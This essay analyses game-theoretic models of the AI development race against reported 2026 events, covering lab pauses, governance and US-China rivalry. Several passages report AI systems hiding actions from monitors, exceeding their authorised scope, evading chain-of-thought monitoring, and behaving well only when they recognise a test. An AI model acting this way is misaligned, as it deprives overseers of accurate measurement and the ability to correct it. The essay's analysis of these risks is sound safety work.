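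Meta's delay was the longest, and so the hardest to reconcile with a race. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as good for Meta too. In a post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reprints in full, he called it the right thing "for people and for us" and said that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. He gave no dates and did not say what Meta had fixed, and any company with a late product has a reason to describe the delay as prudence.

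Rivals did not visibly wait for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August, and during the September pause Anthropic launched a new Opus and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. This is still consistent with pacing, because followers in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium also race until they catch up. But the leader in that equilibrium waits until safety or a rival catches up, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI waited that long. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not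 verified this.

A pause that no incident had prompted, and that continued while a rival took the developer's customers, would be better evidence of restraint against self-interest. None of these five cases involved such a pause. But they also don't show that developers would refuse to make that sacrifice, since none of these developers had to make it.

### Safety that helps a developer compete

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution lowers a team's score, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Zuckerberg takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that alignment, or making a model do what people intend, is becoming one of the main things that set products apart, and that labs that neglect it will fall behind.

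OpenAI already sells alignment as a feature. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". It also reports a test, built after the July break-in, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

If teams can reach a safety level of 0.5 without losing speed, and only further precautions slow them down, the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model falls as much as it would under a legal floor of 0.5, because in both cases the trailing team cannot gain by going below 0.5. Even two tied teams would face a 50% risk of disaster instead of a certain one.

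Safety improvements that attract customers can increase total danger. If a developer halves the chance of an accident per task and customers then give its agents three times as many tasks, accidents rise by 50%. A developer that controls its agents better can also trust them with more of its research, which speeds up the race between developers.

Other precautions still require substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. If a lab monitored everything it did this way, it would get a sixth less work done with the same computing power, and a 12-month project limited by computing power would take 14.4 months. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way.

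A modeller can reply that "safety" should mean only the precautions that developers would not take anyway. Customers notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, but not when it refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. With this definition, the race models still apply to most precautions that prevent catastrophes. That seems right, but the models' numbers are then hard to apply, because nobody knows how many precautions developers would take anyway.

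### Disagreement about the danger

Some modellers explicitly assume that their players agree about the risk. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries with the same information and the same view of the risks choose between normal and accelerated development. They are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

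Executives do not appear to agree about the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic warns investors that it could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in September that safety is an engineering problem and that people can control systems they have built, so there is less need for new regulation or a slowdown. Zuckerberg said he agreed with Huang, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). These statements are imperfect evidence of what anyone believes, since Huang was selling chips to competing AI developers and Anthropic sells models partly on its reputation for caution.

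Disagreement about the risk is more dangerous when there are more developers. Suppose the true probability of disaster is 40%, and each developer will be careful only if it puts the probability above 25%. If their estimates are independent and spread evenly between 20% and 60%, they are right on average, but each developer has a 12.5% chance of estimating below 25%. The chance that at least one does is 23% with two developers and 49% with five. Polborn's finding that extra developers can make everyone more careful is therefore less reassuring when each judges the danger separately.

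A warning that all developers see can still widen their disagreement about risk. Suppose one executive thinks there is a 10% chance that developing advanced agents is dangerous, and another thinks 50%. If a break-in like July's is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, seeing one should raise the first estimate to 36% and the second to 83%. Both executives are more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 48 percentage points.

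Assuming that players agree about the danger separates the problem of disagreement from the problem of incentives to race. If players who agree still race, persuading the optimists will not be enough to stop them. Abraham and colleagues likewise want to separate risks that come from the technology from risks that countries could reduce by cooperating. This defence works better for the pessimistic results than for the hopeful ones, because disagreement usually won't stop firms from racing but may stop them from pacing.

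### Who decides, and what they want

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the share structure gives public shareholders no say in how the company is run.

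Anthropic's seven founders largely control the company through a special class of shares. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. The trust takes over once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust seems better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

Even slight concern for outsiders can change the result in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.4, firms race because racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.400. If each firm also counted the harm to others as a loss of 0.15 to itself, which is less than half of what it earns by pacing, racing would be worth only 0.399 and both firms would prefer pacing.

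A sense of mission can also make a race more dangerous. Founders who believe that only they can be trusted with powerful AI will be more averse to a rival winning, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic's prospectus fits this reading at least as well as the altruistic one. According to thezvi, the company will not slow down alone, and its core plan is to have AI improve its own successors; it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

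Contracts limit what founders can do, regardless of their intentions. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Pausing all its work would leave chips idle at great expense. Pausing only training would cost less, because Anthropic could use those chips to serve customers waiting for capacity.

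Existing game theory models can still handle this, because they need players with consistent aims, and those aims can include more than money. A company controlled by a few founders may fit the assumption of a single decision-maker better than one whose shareholders disagree. Competition for capital could also push unusual companies to behave like ordinary ones. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were similar despite the companies' different structures, which is slight evidence for this, but both companies were reacting to similar incidents.

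### Safety that nobody can measure

The measurements got worse in 2026. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI reported that this works substantially less well for GPT-6 Astra, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's, but Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

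An example shows why he could be right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does half the time. Its measured failure rate is 5%. If its successor misbehaves in 20% of tasks but recognises three quarters of the tests, its measured rate is also 5%, even though it misbehaves twice as often outside tests.

Results for one version may also not hold for the next. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in OpenAI's test, yet within a month OpenAI shelved the next version, partly because of problems with scope and authorisation.

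Poor measurement of safety weakens the remedies more than the race models. A team can neglect safety to win whether or not anyone can measure the neglect, but a legal minimum for safety, a market in risk permits or an audited pledge needs measurements that people trust. If a rule rewards good scores, developers may also train models to do well on the test without making them safer.

Pacing also depends on measuring the safety threshold accurately. If two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slightly overestimate the threshold and pace just above the real one, their value at a hazard of 0.9 is 0.294 instead of the 0.400 they expect. They would have done better by racing, which yields 0.345, because pacing above the threshold carries the same danger as racing but with slower profit growth.

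One defence of the game-theoretic models is that disasters depend on how safe an AI system really is, and players can act on estimates of that safety. Random errors in those estimates matter less than errors that grow as AI systems become more capable. Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could cause such growing errors. Regulators could check procedures instead of relying on safety estimates. For example, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors notice something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. An auditor can check whether this happens without knowing how safe the system is, but the procedure is of little use if the monitors miss what the system is doing.

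### Governments in the game

In most of the models, a law or subsidy is a setting the analyst can change, but real governments care who wins. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that the United States has set up a de facto licensing system for American AI models as part of its bid for technological dominance.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. The paper then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes competition worse.

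Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 a year if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves it with 0. If the game is played once, each country does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does. Repetition normally favors cooperation. If each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, permanent cooperation is worth 30, while a country that breaks it and faces sabotage ever after gets 13. But the threat of retaliation fails if sabotage is likely enough to secure a decisive weapon. If that weapon were worth a total of 100 as of the following year, a 21% chance of gaining it would be enough to end cooperation.

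Root's final version is more hopeful because it adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous technology, which could create conditions for cooperation. If sabotage by either country in the example also adds an expected loss of 2 to both, a country facing a cooperative rival gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging. Against a rival that sabotages, it still does better to sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma of this kind, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other. Whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends largely on how much of the danger both countries expect to share.

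Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could deter a state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because the state would expect its rivals to disable the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that this threat is not credible without nuclear weapons. If so, sabotage cannot deter a determined state, and the countries are back in an ordinary race.

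The United States and China may have different goals for AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies their aims. Private investment drives American AI, which leads in software and large models, while state planning drives Chinese AI, which leads in physical applications. If each country minds the other's success less than the race models assume, both can be more careful.

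Governments also change firms' incentives. If an accident had a 20% chance of prompting a law that would cost a developer 50, that would add 10 to the accident's expected cost. This gives developers another selfish reason to pause after a break-in. A government that fears falling behind abroad could have the opposite effect by rewarding speed or refusing to enforce its own rules.

Treating the law as fixed is reasonable when studying a two-week pause, because legislation usually takes much longer, but it is less reasonable for a race that lasts years. Two-player models may suit countries better than companies, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. But in their main model each side sees the other's progress immediately, and a government can hide a project for longer than a company can keep a finished product off the market.
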